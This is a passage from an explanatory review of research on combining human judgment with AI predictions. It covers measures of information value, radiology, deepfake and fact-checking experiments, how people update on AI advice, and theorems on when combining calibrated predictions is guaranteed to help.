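Patients 1, 6 and 7 have lost weight. The reasoner gets one of these three right with only the doctor's answers and all three with the true signal, so the ILIV is 0.67. Of the seven patients who have not lost weight, she gets six right either way, so the ILIV is zero. Weighting these values by the number of patients gives the ACIV of 0.2 again. A reminder about weight loss would therefore help the doctor only with patients who have lost weight.

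The formula also covers false information. If someone told the reasoner that all seven other patients had lost weight, she would answer "tumour" for patients 8, 9 and 10 as well and get only three of the seven right, which gives an ILIV of −0.43. Guo and colleagues need this case for their explanation method.

### ILIV-SHAP and the house-price experiment

SHAP is a common method for explaining a model's prediction by dividing it among the input features. For each feature, it averages how much the prediction changes once that feature's value is known, over all combinations of other features that could already be known. In one example from the house-price experiment, an AI valued a house built in 1900 at $134,900, and SHAP attributed a drop of $13,300 to the house's lack of a fireplace.

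*ILIV-SHAP* does the same calculation but replaces the predicted price with the prediction's ILIV, its worth to an ideal reasoner who already has people's guesses. A feature can therefore have a large effect on the predicted price but a small ILIV-SHAP score, for example if people already take good account of it. When only some features are known, the model's average prediction differs from its final one, so the ILIV has to be defined for values other than the final prediction.

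Guo and colleagues tested the method on the 421 people who guessed house prices in Ames, Iowa, before and after seeing an AI's prediction. Participants saw six features of each house. Two of them, the year of remodelling and the material quality, appeared only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on altered scales, so people could make little use of them. One AI used only the four features that people could understand. The other used all six, with noise added to keep it from being more accurate. Both explained 81% of the variation in prices, but the six-feature AI had an ACIV of 4.6 percentage points of error, compared with 2.0 for the four-feature AI.

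Each AI came with no explanation, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values plus highlights on the features with high ILIV-SHAP scores. The table shows how much the AI reduced people's average error, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Six-feature AI | Four-feature AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| SHAP | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |
| All three groups | 6.24 | 5.96 |

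With the six-feature AI, the highlights increased the gain by about one point, a significant difference from both SHAP alone and no explanation. With the four-feature AI, the group that saw highlights gained about one point less than the others. Highlights may therefore be harmful when an AI has little to add, although Guo and colleagues did not test this comparison. Their intervals are also probably too narrow, because the interval for the best group, 6.50 to 7.38, matches a calculation that treats 840 answers from 70 people as independent.

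Guo and colleagues conclude that the AI with more complementary information helped people more. Its advantage across all three groups was 0.28 points, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.555) and came entirely from the people who saw the highlights. In the other groups, the four-feature AI helped slightly more.

One reason ACIV predicted the gains so poorly is that it measures improvement over the best possible use of people's guesses, not over the guesses themselves. The four-feature AI could reduce the error of that best use by only 2.0 points, but it reduced people's actual error by more than 5. At least 3 of those points must have come from correcting mistakes that an ideal reasoner could have corrected without the AI, such as a habit of guessing too low.

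Guo and colleagues also analysed existing data from 1,088 people who judged paintings, sarcasm, incomes and photographs of cities with AI advice. Paintings ranked first and sarcasm second, both in the AI's ACIV and in how much people's scores improved. Cities and incomes ranked in opposite orders on the two measures. In every task, people gained less than 40% of what the AI's advice could have added to their first answers.

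### Chest X-rays and deepfakes

In a medical demonstration, Guo and colleagues trained five image models on 12,228 chest X-rays to predict heart trouble, which they defined by two blood tests. The human decisions came from radiologists' written reports, which software had reduced to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain". The total information value was the gain an ideal reasoner could get from the reports and all five models together. Each model provided information beyond the reports worth at least 20% of this total, and the reports also provided some information that each model lacked.

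The 20% figure overstates what the radiologists missed, because the payoff scored probabilities, while the labels taken from their reports allowed only three answers. Some of the information the models seemed to add may have been in the reports before the software reduced them to labels.

The choice of payoff doesn't change which model adds the most to the reports. Any payoff for a yes-or-no question is equivalent to a mixture of simple ones, each with a single probability at which the best action changes. Guo and colleagues checked these probabilities in steps of 0.01, and a model called VisionTransformer added the most at every one. A hospital could therefore prefer it without first deciding how much worse a missed diagnosis is than a false alarm.

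The other demonstration uses an experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues, in which 5,524 people estimated the probability that a video was a deepfake, saw an AI's prediction, and could then revise their answer. The signals also included seven hand-labelled features of the videos, such as blurriness. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total information value, people's first answers 15% and their revised answers 30%. Although people had seen the AI's prediction, their revised answers contained less than half as much information as the prediction did.

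Knowing whether a face flickered would have added more to people's answers than to the AI's, so pointing out flicker might help people. Knowing whether a video showed a person with dark skin would have added more to the AI's predictions than to people's, which suggests that people were already using it. But a positive value is not enough reason to recommend a signal. Skin colour may have been informative only because of how the dataset's makers chose the videos, and few people would want a detector to rely on it.

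Seeing the AI's prediction hardly changed how much the seven features could still add to people's answers. Guo, Hartline and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about these videos in a 2024 workshop paper, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, using an earlier version of the measure.

### Testing for knowledge that an algorithm lacks

ACIV can also measure what the person knows that the AI's predictions don't contain, with the AI's predictions as D and the person's answers as V. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test for whether people add information that no algorithm could get from a given set of inputs. The residual term C in the lens model served a similar purpose, but it depended on a particular linear formula.

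The data cover 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians decided whether to admit each patient. They can use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which adds up points for nine inputs such as blood pressure and pulse. Admitting a patient was correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. Sending a patient home was correct if neither happened and the patient was not readmitted within 30 days.

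| Rule | Admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Patients without one who were sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score looks better than the physicians, although the physicians seem to have accepted many needless admissions in order to miss almost nobody. But they may still have known something useful. For example, the score ignores blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous.

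The test, called ExpertTest, starts by pairing patients whose nine inputs are identical or nearly so. Suppose a physician admitted one patient of a pair and sent the other home, and only the admitted one had a bad outcome. Any algorithm limited to the nine inputs would treat two identical patients alike. If physicians also had no other useful information, the opposite pair of decisions would have been just as likely. So the researchers made 1,000 copies of the data and, in each copy, swapped the two decisions in each pair with probability one half. The p-value is roughly the share of copies with no more errors than the real data.

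With 1,000 pairs of identical patients, swapping the physicians' decisions made no difference in 956, because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. In 42 of the other 44, the original decisions fit the outcomes better than the swapped ones (p < 0.001). With only 100 pairs, swapping made a difference in six, and the original decisions fit better in five of them (p = 0.061).

The evidence that the physicians' decisions contained extra information is strong, but the amount of information is small. Random swapping would have got about 22 of the 44 pairs right, so the physicians' extra knowledge prevented about 40 errors among 2,000 patients, or 2 percentage points of accuracy. The physicians admitted both patients in most pairs, so they might have shown more knowledge if the researchers had recorded how worried they were about each patient.

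The test covers only algorithms limited to the nine inputs, so an algorithm with access to more of the patients' records might learn some of what the physicians knew. Alur and colleagues also assume that the decisions did not affect the outcomes. This is more plausible because specialists, not the emergency physicians, decided on treatment, but a patient in a hospital bed may still be more likely to get an urgent procedure than one who recovers at home. This could make the decisions match the outcomes even if the physicians had no extra knowledge.

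Alur and colleagues describe a positive result as necessary for complementary performance, but someone still has to find a way to combine the physicians' knowledge with the score.

### Using human judgment where algorithms run out

Most patients have the same nine inputs as at least one other patient in the data, but large groups of identical patients are rare. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, grouped 2,893 of the bleeding patients by these inputs and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. Groups this small are enough to detect extra knowledge on average, but not to identify which patients it helps.

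Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, group cases more broadly. They choose a class of algorithms that someone could realistically use, and call a group of cases *algorithmically indistinguishable* if none of those algorithms can predict differences in outcome within the group. Formally, the covariance between each algorithm's prediction and the outcome, which is zero when the two have no linear relation, must be no larger than a small number α. Within each group, the researchers ignore the algorithms and fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the human's judgment. Alur and colleagues prove that, in each group,

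error of the line + 4 · Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of any algorithm in the class + 2α,

where Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the human's judgment and the errors are average squared errors. The 4 comes from the fact that a judgment between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4.

Suppose that half of the scans in a group show a tumour and the algorithms can't tell which. The best they can do is report 50% for every scan, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. If a doctor is right on 70% of each kind of scan, her answers have a covariance of 0.10 with the truth. The fitted line turns her answers into 70% and 30%, which lowers the error by 0.04 to 0.21, as the formula predicts. If she were guessing, the covariance would be zero and the line would give 50% whatever she answered.

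Alur and colleagues tried the method on the task of detecting atelectasis, a full or partial collapse of the lung, in 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. They took the majority vote of five other radiologists as the truth. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. But on 148 of the X-rays, all eight algorithms answered "yes", so their answers could not distinguish between these patients. The rates they report imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition and 42 did not.

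| Reader | Right on the 106 with the condition | Right on the 42 without | Right on all 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists did better than every algorithm on these images, as measured by the correlation between answers and truth, which is zero for anyone who always gives the same answer. By accuracy, two of the radiologists got one more image right than the algorithms did, and the third got nine fewer. If a false alarm counted twice as much as a miss, following the algorithms would lose 84 points, and following a radiologist would lose between 65 and 75, depending on which one. As with the second reader in the biopsy example, the value of the human judgment depends on the payoff.

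The radiologists, like the algorithms, saw only the X-rays, so they had no private information. They saw something in the images that the algorithms' yes-or-no answers did not capture, and a better algorithm might learn to detect it. They may also have agreed with the five radiologists whose judgments served as the ground truth partly because of their shared training.

A larger class of algorithms leaves less for people to add. Alur and colleagues tested this using photographs of groups who had just played an escape-room game, from which people guessed whether each group had escaped. They trained a model that no small decision tree could substantially improve on. It was right on 72.2% of the photographs, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human judges, but people's guesses still helped to predict the outcome within every set of photographs that the model scored similarly.

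For the bleeding patients, the researchers used all decision trees of up to three levels, with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score as an extra input. This reduced more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups. The physicians' decisions still contained information that none of the trees could provide. With only seven groups, a hospital has enough patients in each to decide where to ask for a physician's opinion and where to rely on the score.

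## Whether people reach the benchmark

Even if a hospital knows which of its doctors' opinions would improve on an algorithm, it may not get that improvement, because doctors usually combine the algorithm's advice with their own judgment themselves. The fullest test of how well professionals do this is an experiment with 227 radiologists, first reported in 2023. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that an AI more accurate than most of the radiologists did not improve their diagnoses on average.

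### The radiology experiment

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospital system. For each possible finding, they set a slider to the probability that it was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or the middle of the chest.

The AI, a neural network called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image to give a probability for each finding. The researchers separately varied whether the radiologist saw these probabilities and whether she saw the patient's history, which consisted of vital signs, laboratory results and the referring doctor's notes.

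Radiologists' time is expensive, so everyone worked under several conditions. One group of 159 each read 60 patients once, 15 under each of the four conditions. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, each read 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings. The other 35 each read 50 patients without the AI and then the same 50 with it. Repeated readings show how a radiologist's view of a patient changed with the AI, but a second look might have changed it anyway. The researchers found no sign that the order of the readings affected diagnostic quality.

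Before starting, the participants read how the AI had compared with radiologists in earlier research, studied 50 example patients with its predictions, and had to pass a comprehension test. About 60% had already used AI tools in radiology.

Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York to judge every patient. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. Accuracy here means agreement with these experts. Since the experts trained much as the participants did, they may share some of the participants' mistakes, which would make the participants look more accurate than they are. Several other ways of setting the reference standard led to the same conclusions.

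### What the AI and the patient history added

Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI with the radiologists by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. To see what an ideal combination could achieve, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the experts' verdict from the AI's probability and the probability the radiologist gave without the AI. The regression's AUC was 0.88, higher than that of 86% of the radiologists.

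The remaining 14% did better than this "optimal" combination because the regression gives every radiologist's report the same weight. An ideal reasoner who knew which radiologist was reporting would give more weight to the best ones, so 0.88 is a low estimate of the benchmark.

The radiologists' average *deviation*, the gap between their stated probability and the experts' verdict (0 or 1), was about 0.22. Seeing the patient's history reduced it by 4%. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to the AI's but did not significantly change their average deviation. They did better with the AI when it was confident that a finding was absent, but worse when it was uncertain.

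The losses don't necessarily show bad reasoning. Extra information can't hurt an ideal reasoner, but deviation is not a proper score, so a correct revision can increase it. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 10%, and the AI's prediction should raise it to 30%. If she makes this revision, her expected deviation rises from 0.34 to 0.42. Her rate of wrong decisions could rise for a similar reason, because most of the radiologists acted as if a missed finding were about twice as bad as a false alarm, and someone who weighs errors that way should accept more false alarms.

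A better test scores an ideal reasoner in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues trained a flexible prediction model, gradient-boosted trees, to predict the experts' verdict from the AI's probabilities and all the probabilities the radiologist had given for that patient without the AI. They used its predictions as the Bayesian answer. They then sorted the cases by what would happen to someone who treated the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading. The table shows how much the AI changed the deviation in each group. Negative numbers mean improvement.

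| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of cases | Radiologists | Simulated Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| She revises in the right direction, but not too far | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| She revises in the right direction, but too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| She revises in the wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by these shares, the radiologists' changes cancel out almost exactly, while the Bayesian's deviation falls by about 0.08, roughly a third of the average. The Bayesian answers come from a model fitted to the same experiment, so the size of that gain is less certain than its direction.

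### How the radiologists combined the two opinions

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used a model that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980 to describe errors in updating. It puts a weight on each term of Bayes' rule in log-odds form:

log-odds with the AI = b · log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d · log-odds without the AI.

An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1 and calculates the likelihood ratio given what she already knows. The researchers compared three versions of the model. In the version that clearly fitted best, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. A prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 4 therefore multiplied them by only about 1.4.

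A radiologist whose only error was giving the AI too little weight would still always revise in the right direction, and under the model's assumptions would be better off with the AI than without it. Neglecting the overlap between her information and the AI's can make her revise in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has the finding, and a radiologist who has seen a faint shadow puts the chance at 50%. The AI predicts 30%. Because this is above the 10% base rate, it looks like evidence for the finding, and with the estimated weights she would move up to 59%. But the AI's prediction also reflects the shadow. If AI predictions are usually well above 30% when a radiologist is this suspicious, then 30% is evidence against the finding, and the correct probability might be 35%.

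The weights describe the average radiologist, but individuals varied widely, and 48% did better with the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for traits that predict who gains, using the same 227 radiologists but all 15 findings with AI predictions. Across these findings, the AI raised average accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own gained more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy also gained more, by about half a point for each standard deviation. This second result is fragile because it was not significant when Martin measured calibration by expected calibration error.

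### Delegating whole cases

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own judgment, a hospital can avoid asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best policy for using the AI's prediction to send each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI. They put the cost of a reading at $10 and varied the cost of a missed finding. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best policy has the AI decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists decide 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. This policy makes fewer costly errors than having a radiologist read everything, and saves $4.90 a patient.

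If radiologists were Bayesian, the best policy would never withhold the AI's prediction from them. It would still leave 21% of cases to the AI when a miss costs $10,000, because no radiologist's opinion would change the decision in those cases.

The savings depend on considering one finding at a time. If the AI can rule out a cloudy lung but a radiologist still has to open the scan to look for a broken rib, the hospital saves little.

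### Laboratory evidence on overlap and reliance

Radiologists' private impressions are hard to observe, but in a laboratory the experimenter controls what people know. In an experiment published in 2019 by the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann, participants estimated a hidden number from four equally reliable computer signals. In one condition they saw all four. In the other, they saw the first signal and three reports, each of which averaged the first signal with one of the others. If the signals are 40, 10, 20 and 30, the participant sees 40, 25, 30 and 35. The participant can recover the original signals with simple arithmetic, and their average is 25. Averaging the numbers on the screen gives 32.5, because the first signal gets five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter.

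Many participants made this mistake, although most had the skills to avoid it. Pointing them to the underlying independent signals had a large effect on their answers. The main difficulty seems to be noticing the overlap. This is harder for a radiologist, because nobody can tell her which parts of her impression the AI shares.

How people weigh advice is also hard to observe if they see the AI's answer immediately, because nobody knows what they would have answered alone. In 2022, Heliodoro Tejeda and colleagues addressed this with a statistical model of hidden reliance strategies. It uses other cases to estimate a person's likely unaided answer and confidence, then infers how readily they adopt the AI's answer at different levels of their own and the AI's confidence. The researchers checked the model with two experiments, one that showed people the AI's answer immediately and another that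 asked for their own answer first. The inferred strategies closely matched the ones people used. A model of this kind could replace the sampled human answers that Guo and colleagues needed to reanalyse the admission questions, but it describes what people do and doesn't show whether a better strategy exists.

The broadest evidence across tasks is still the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. It found losses for human-AI teams in tasks that required a decision and significantly better performance in tasks that involved creating something.

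### Lay people and a language model

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared people with a statistical combination of the same inputs in a very different task. Online participants judged whether statements written from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, estimate the probability that each statement was true without web access, then calibrated its estimates. In the first experiment, all 1,501 participants saw the calibrated probabilities. The researchers used the results to predict how well other arrangements would work, then tested five arrangements on new participants.

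| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People who don't see the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People who always see it | 72.3% |
| People who see only one of three levels (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people who don't see its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people who see it | 74.9% |
| Statistical combination of the AI's probability and people's answers | 75.3% |

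About 65% of the statements were true, so someone who always answered "true" would have scored almost as well as the unassisted people. Showing people the AI's probability helped, but they did worse than the AI whenever it was confident and better when it was unsure. For example, when the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, they were right 62% of the time.

The last row is a lower bound on the benchmark because it uses only the probabilities that people reported after seeing the AI's, not everything they knew. Even so, the researchers estimate that bad updating accounts for at least 7.7% of the errors made by people who saw the AI's probability.

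The fact-checkers also gave the AI too little weight relative to themselves, but for a different reason. In Grether's model, they gave the AI a weight of about 0.8 and their own judgment about 1.6, compared with 0.26 and 0.88 for the radiologists. The fact-checkers were overconfident, and 29% of the statements they called certainly false were true. The researchers estimate that a Bayesian with the same information would have been 2.2 points more accurate, and that correcting people's overconfidence alone would recover 1.7 of those points. Radiologists would instead need to trust the AI more.

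This experiment provides little evidence about double counting, because people's judgments and the AI's were only weakly correlated among cases with the same true answer. It also relies on the assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Amin and colleagues point out that this assumption typically fails when the person and the AI share information.

In a 2026 revision, the researchers estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model with web access. It was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements. They predicted that people who saw all its probabilities and decided for themselves would be right on 83.0%. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of the statements but raise accuracy only to 86.7%. The researchers did not test these predictions on people, who might behave differently with a model they know to be better.

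### Ways to close the gap

Brief training and feedback have done little to help people reach the benchmark. The fact-checkers learned the correct answer after every statement, but their accuracy barely changed over the session. The radiologists' 50 examples did not help much either. In the income experiment by Ma and colleagues, the practice probably taught people more about the task than about when to follow the AI.

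Longer experience changes how much people rely on an AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned how good the AI was, or they may have stopped checking. The lower rejection rate shows that they relied on the AI more, but not that they got better at choosing when to rely on it.

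Telling people how accurate an AI is can work when they know almost nothing about the task, as it did in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment. But the radiologists had also seen accuracy figures. More trust might hurt them if they kept ignoring the overlap. The radiologist who moved from 50% to 59% after seeing the AI's 30% prediction would move to 79% if she gave it full weight.

Designers can also change what the AI discloses. In the fact-checking experiment, three levels of confidence worked as well as exact probabilities. Withholding the AI's probability when it was unsure barely reduced performance, provided that the AI decided the cases on which it was confident. Radiologists' decisions got worse when the AI was unsure, so withholding uncertain predictions should improve them. Designers could also exaggerate the AI's probabilities to offset people's habit of underweighting them, but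 Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky warn that this may stop working once people notice.

A more ambitious approach is to train AI systems on what people miss. Amin and colleagues recommend this, and Alex Moehring suggested it in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Treating the AI's predictions as independent would then no longer be a mistake. Guo and colleagues' highlights on house features are a step in this direction.

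The most direct remedy is to let an algorithm combine people's probabilities with the AI's. In both experiments, a formula that did this did better than people who saw the AI's probabilities. But the people who reported the probabilities didn't know a formula would use them. A radiologist who thinks the formula gives her too little weight could report 95% when she believes 70%, which would distort the formula's input. This problem hardly matters for the fact-checkers, because dividing the cases between people and the AI came within half a point of the formula without anyone having to report to it.

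### Why a person may keep the last word

Who should make the final decision depends on more than accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues note that AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration for clinical decisions typically support a doctor instead of operating alone. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. A doctor can also explain a decision to a patient and answer for it in court.

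People also argue that doctors know things the AI doesn't. The radiology experiment supports this, since patient histories improved the diagnoses and are hard to collect for training an AI. This is a reason to use the doctor's information, but a formula could do that by taking her opinion as an input. Only the argument from responsibility implies that she must make the final decision.

Liability could distort her judgment, for example by making her afraid to rule out anything the AI had flagged. Agarwal and colleagues tested a version of this idea, in which radiologists report whichever probability is higher, their own or the AI's. It fitted the data worse than their model, because radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

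In fact-checking, the best arrangement in which the AI decided some cases was 2.6 points more accurate than showing people all its probabilities and leaving every decision to them. The predicted difference with GPT-5.6 Sol is 3.7 points. Whether human responsibility is worth that loss of accuracy depends on the decision. If the person approves nearly everything without looking, a hospital pays for her time but gets little of the responsibility it wanted.

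### In what sense the benchmark is achievable

The benchmark is achievable in the sense that some decision rule earns its score from the available signals, whether or not people do. In the fact-checking experiment, a working system of people and an AI came within half a point of the statistical combination, even though nobody in it reasoned like a Bayesian. A regression with two inputs beat most of the radiologists.

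How well a trained person could do depends on how complicated the best rule is. In the earlier example where the classifier and the doctor are each either sure or unsure, following whoever is more confident reaches the full 85%, and a doctor could learn that rule in a minute. But when the best rule is a set of gradient-boosted trees, a radiologist can't apply it in her head. A fair standard for her is the best score from rules she could learn and apply, which lies somewhere between her present score and the benchmark. None of these experiments trained people until they stopped improving, so nobody knows how close that standard is to the benchmark.

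Untrained people in a hurry will do even worse, and the evidence above may overstate how well they do. The radiologists had no time limit and took 2.8 minutes per patient, and the fact-checkers could spend as long as they liked on each statement. A gap measured under these conditions could widen in a busy clinic.

Some of the shortfall may be sensible, because attention takes time and effort. A benchmark can include this by subtracting the cost of looking from the payoff. In the sure/unsure example, the doctor's readings raise accuracy from 80% to 85%. If each reading costs $10, reading every scan is worthwhile only if a wrong answer costs more than $200. But when the classifier is sure, the ideal decision-maker follows it whatever the doctor thinks. If she reads only the half on which it is unsure, accuracy is still 85%, and the readings are worthwhile once a wrong answer costs more than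 $100. Skipping the other half is part of the best policy. The fact-checkers did something similar, spending about 40% less time on a statement that the AI called certainly true than on one it rated at 50%.

Researchers have to estimate the effort of paying attention from something outside the data, such as wages or measured reading times. Otherwise they could explain away any mistake by assuming that avoiding it would have taken too much effort. Saving effort doesn't easily explain the radiologists' mistakes, either. They spent 4% longer on each patient when they had the AI's predictions, and they revised their probabilities in the wrong direction on almost a quarter of cases. Ignoring the AI on those cases would have been quicker and more accurate.

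## Combining when the AI's reliability is unknown

Researchers derived the formulas that beat the radiologists and the fact-checkers from cases whose true answers they already had. A doctor who has just received a new AI tool has no such cases, and neither does a scientist who asks a language model which of her planned experiments will work. Both can compare the AI's answers with their own, but they can't tell how good the AI is until they learn the true answers, which can be slow and expensive. The rational benchmark for their task still exists, because some joint distribution holds whether or not they know it, but they may not be able to count on any gain from the AI.

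### No free lunch

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that even when a doctor and a classifier both give calibrated probabilities, sensible rules for combining them, such as averaging, are not guaranteed to do as well as the less accurate of the two.

In their setup, two or more parties each give a calibrated probability for a yes-or-no question. A rule turns these probabilities into one answer, and the payoff is accuracy. Nobody has data on how the parties' probabilities relate to one another, so the rule has to work for every joint distribution under which all the parties are calibrated. Peng and colleagues call a rule *reliable* if it is always at least as accurate as the least accurate party. They prove that every reliable rule follows the same party on every case, except where another party is certain. (It must also break that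 party's 50-50 ties the same way each time.)

Suppose the doctor estimates a 70% chance of a tumour and the classifier estimates 20%. Choosing the more confident estimate gives "clear", and so does averaging the two, which gives 45%. That answer is always wrong in this pool of 380 scans.

| Scans | Truth | Doctor | Classifier | Answer from either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | tumour | 70% | 20% | clear |
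| 30 | clear | 70% | 0% | clear |
| 280 | clear | 0% | 20% | clear |

The doctor and the classifier are both calibrated. Of the 100 scans that the doctor rates at 70%, 70 show a tumour, and of the 350 that the classifier rates at 20%, 70 do. On their own, the doctor is right on 350 scans and the classifier on 310, and each rule is also right on 310. If we add a second pool of 380 scans in which the doctor and the classifier swap roles, each gets 660 of the 760 scans right (87%), but each rule gets only 620 right (82%).

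The classifier's 20% is accurate on average over 350 scans, but the 70 of them that the doctor rates at 70% all have tumours. The classifier gives 0% to the harmless shadows that fool her, so a scan that worries her and gets 20% from the classifier must have a tumour. A reasoner who knew the joint distribution would get all 760 scans right.

Switching the answer to "tumour" whenever the probabilities are 70% and 20% would work on this pool but fail on another. The general proof uses the same construction. A rule that doesn't always follow the doctor must overrule her on some pair of probabilities. Peng and colleagues build a pool in which that pair occurs only when she is right, so the rule does worse than she does and no better than the classifier. They build a second pool in the same way for a pair on which the rule overrules the classifier, then combine the two pools.

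### Ways around the theorem

A calibrated party that gives 0% or 100% is always right, so it is safe to follow. A confidence of 95% isn't enough, because the 5% of cases that party gets wrong may all be ones where the two parties disagree. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party make the decisions and the other correct only obvious mistakes. Following people who claim certainty is safe only if they are always right when they do, and the fact-checkers were not.

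We can also combine a person's and an AI's judgments without knowing the AI's exact reliability if their errors are independent. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority of jurors is more accurate than any one of them if each is right more than half the time and they err independently. But we have no way to make a doctor and a classifier err independently.

How well a combination performs also depends on the payoff. With squared error, averaging the probabilities never does worse than the worse of the two parties, because the squared error of an average is at most the average of the squared errors. In the pool of 760 scans, the average has a Brier penalty of 0.073, compared with 0.101 for each party, although its yes-or-no answers are less accurate than theirs. Peng and colleagues leave open whether a rule could guarantee complementary performance for payoffs other than accuracy.

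The theorem also covers only deterministic rules. Flipping a coin to decide whom to follow is reliable but not useful, because its accuracy is, on average, halfway between the two parties' accuracies.

These results concern the worst case. The pool above is contrived, and a rule that fails on it may do well on most real tasks. The theorem shows only that a team can't determine from calibrated probabilities which kind of task it has.

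### When the AI is guaranteed to help

Byun and Wilder give the decision-maker more information. She knows how accurate she is and how the AI's answers relate to hers, but not how closely the AI's answers follow the truth, although she may be willing to assume a minimum.

In the basic version of their model, she estimates a number, such as a tumour's growth, and pays the squared error. The errors follow bell curves, and her own estimate is already the best one she can make without the AI. She considers adding a fraction b of the AI's estimate, measured from the average growth. Byun and Wilder ask when a single positive b lowers her expected error for every level of AI quality that she considers possible. Their answer is

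γ < δ · N,

where δ is the lowest covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth that she considers possible, γ is the highest covariance between her errors and the AI's, and N is the share of the variation in her estimates that is noise.

Because she knows how the AI's estimates correlate with hers, the condition reduces to a simpler one:

r(AI, truth) > r(AI, doctor) · r(doctor, truth).

Each r is a correlation, and the one on the left is the lowest she considers possible. The product on the right is the correlation the AI would have with the truth if it only repeated her estimates with noise added. If the AI's correlation is higher than that, its estimates help predict her errors, and she should add a fraction of them. If it is lower, she should subtract a fraction, for the same reason that a weaker judge's estimate should sometimes get a negative weight. If she knew which case held,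 she could improve her estimates either way.

Suppose tumour growth has a standard deviation of 10 mm and the doctor's estimates have a correlation of 0.6 with actual growth, which gives her a typical error of 8 mm and a squared error of 64. The AI's estimates also have a standard deviation of 10 mm, and their correlation with hers is 0.5, so the product of the two correlations is 0.3. The table shows her squared error if she keeps her own estimate at full weight and adds a fraction of the AI's.

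| AI's correlation with the truth | Without the AI | Weight of 0.1 on the AI | Best weight, if she knew the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64 | 67 | 63 (weight −0.1) |
| 0.4 | 64 | 63 | 63 (weight 0.1) |
| 0.6 | 64 | 59 | 55 (weight 0.3) |

If she is sure that the AI's correlation with the truth is at least 0.4, a weight of 0.1 is guaranteed to help. If the correlation could be as low as 0.2 or as high as 0.6, no weight is guaranteed to help, because a positive weight does harm at 0.2 and a negative weight does harm at 0.6.

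An ideal reasoner would not require this much. If she thought the three values equally likely, she would do best with a weight of 0.1, which gives an expected error of 63. A guarantee matters more to someone who doesn't trust her own guesses about the AI.

The condition is easy to meet if the parties' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The AI's estimates then resemble the doctor's only because both follow the truth, so the correlation between the two sets of estimates is at most 0.6 times the AI's correlation with the truth. The product is therefore at most 0.36 times the AI's correlation with the truth, which is always below that correlation. The doctor only has to be sure that the AI's correlation with the truth is above zero by some minimum amount.

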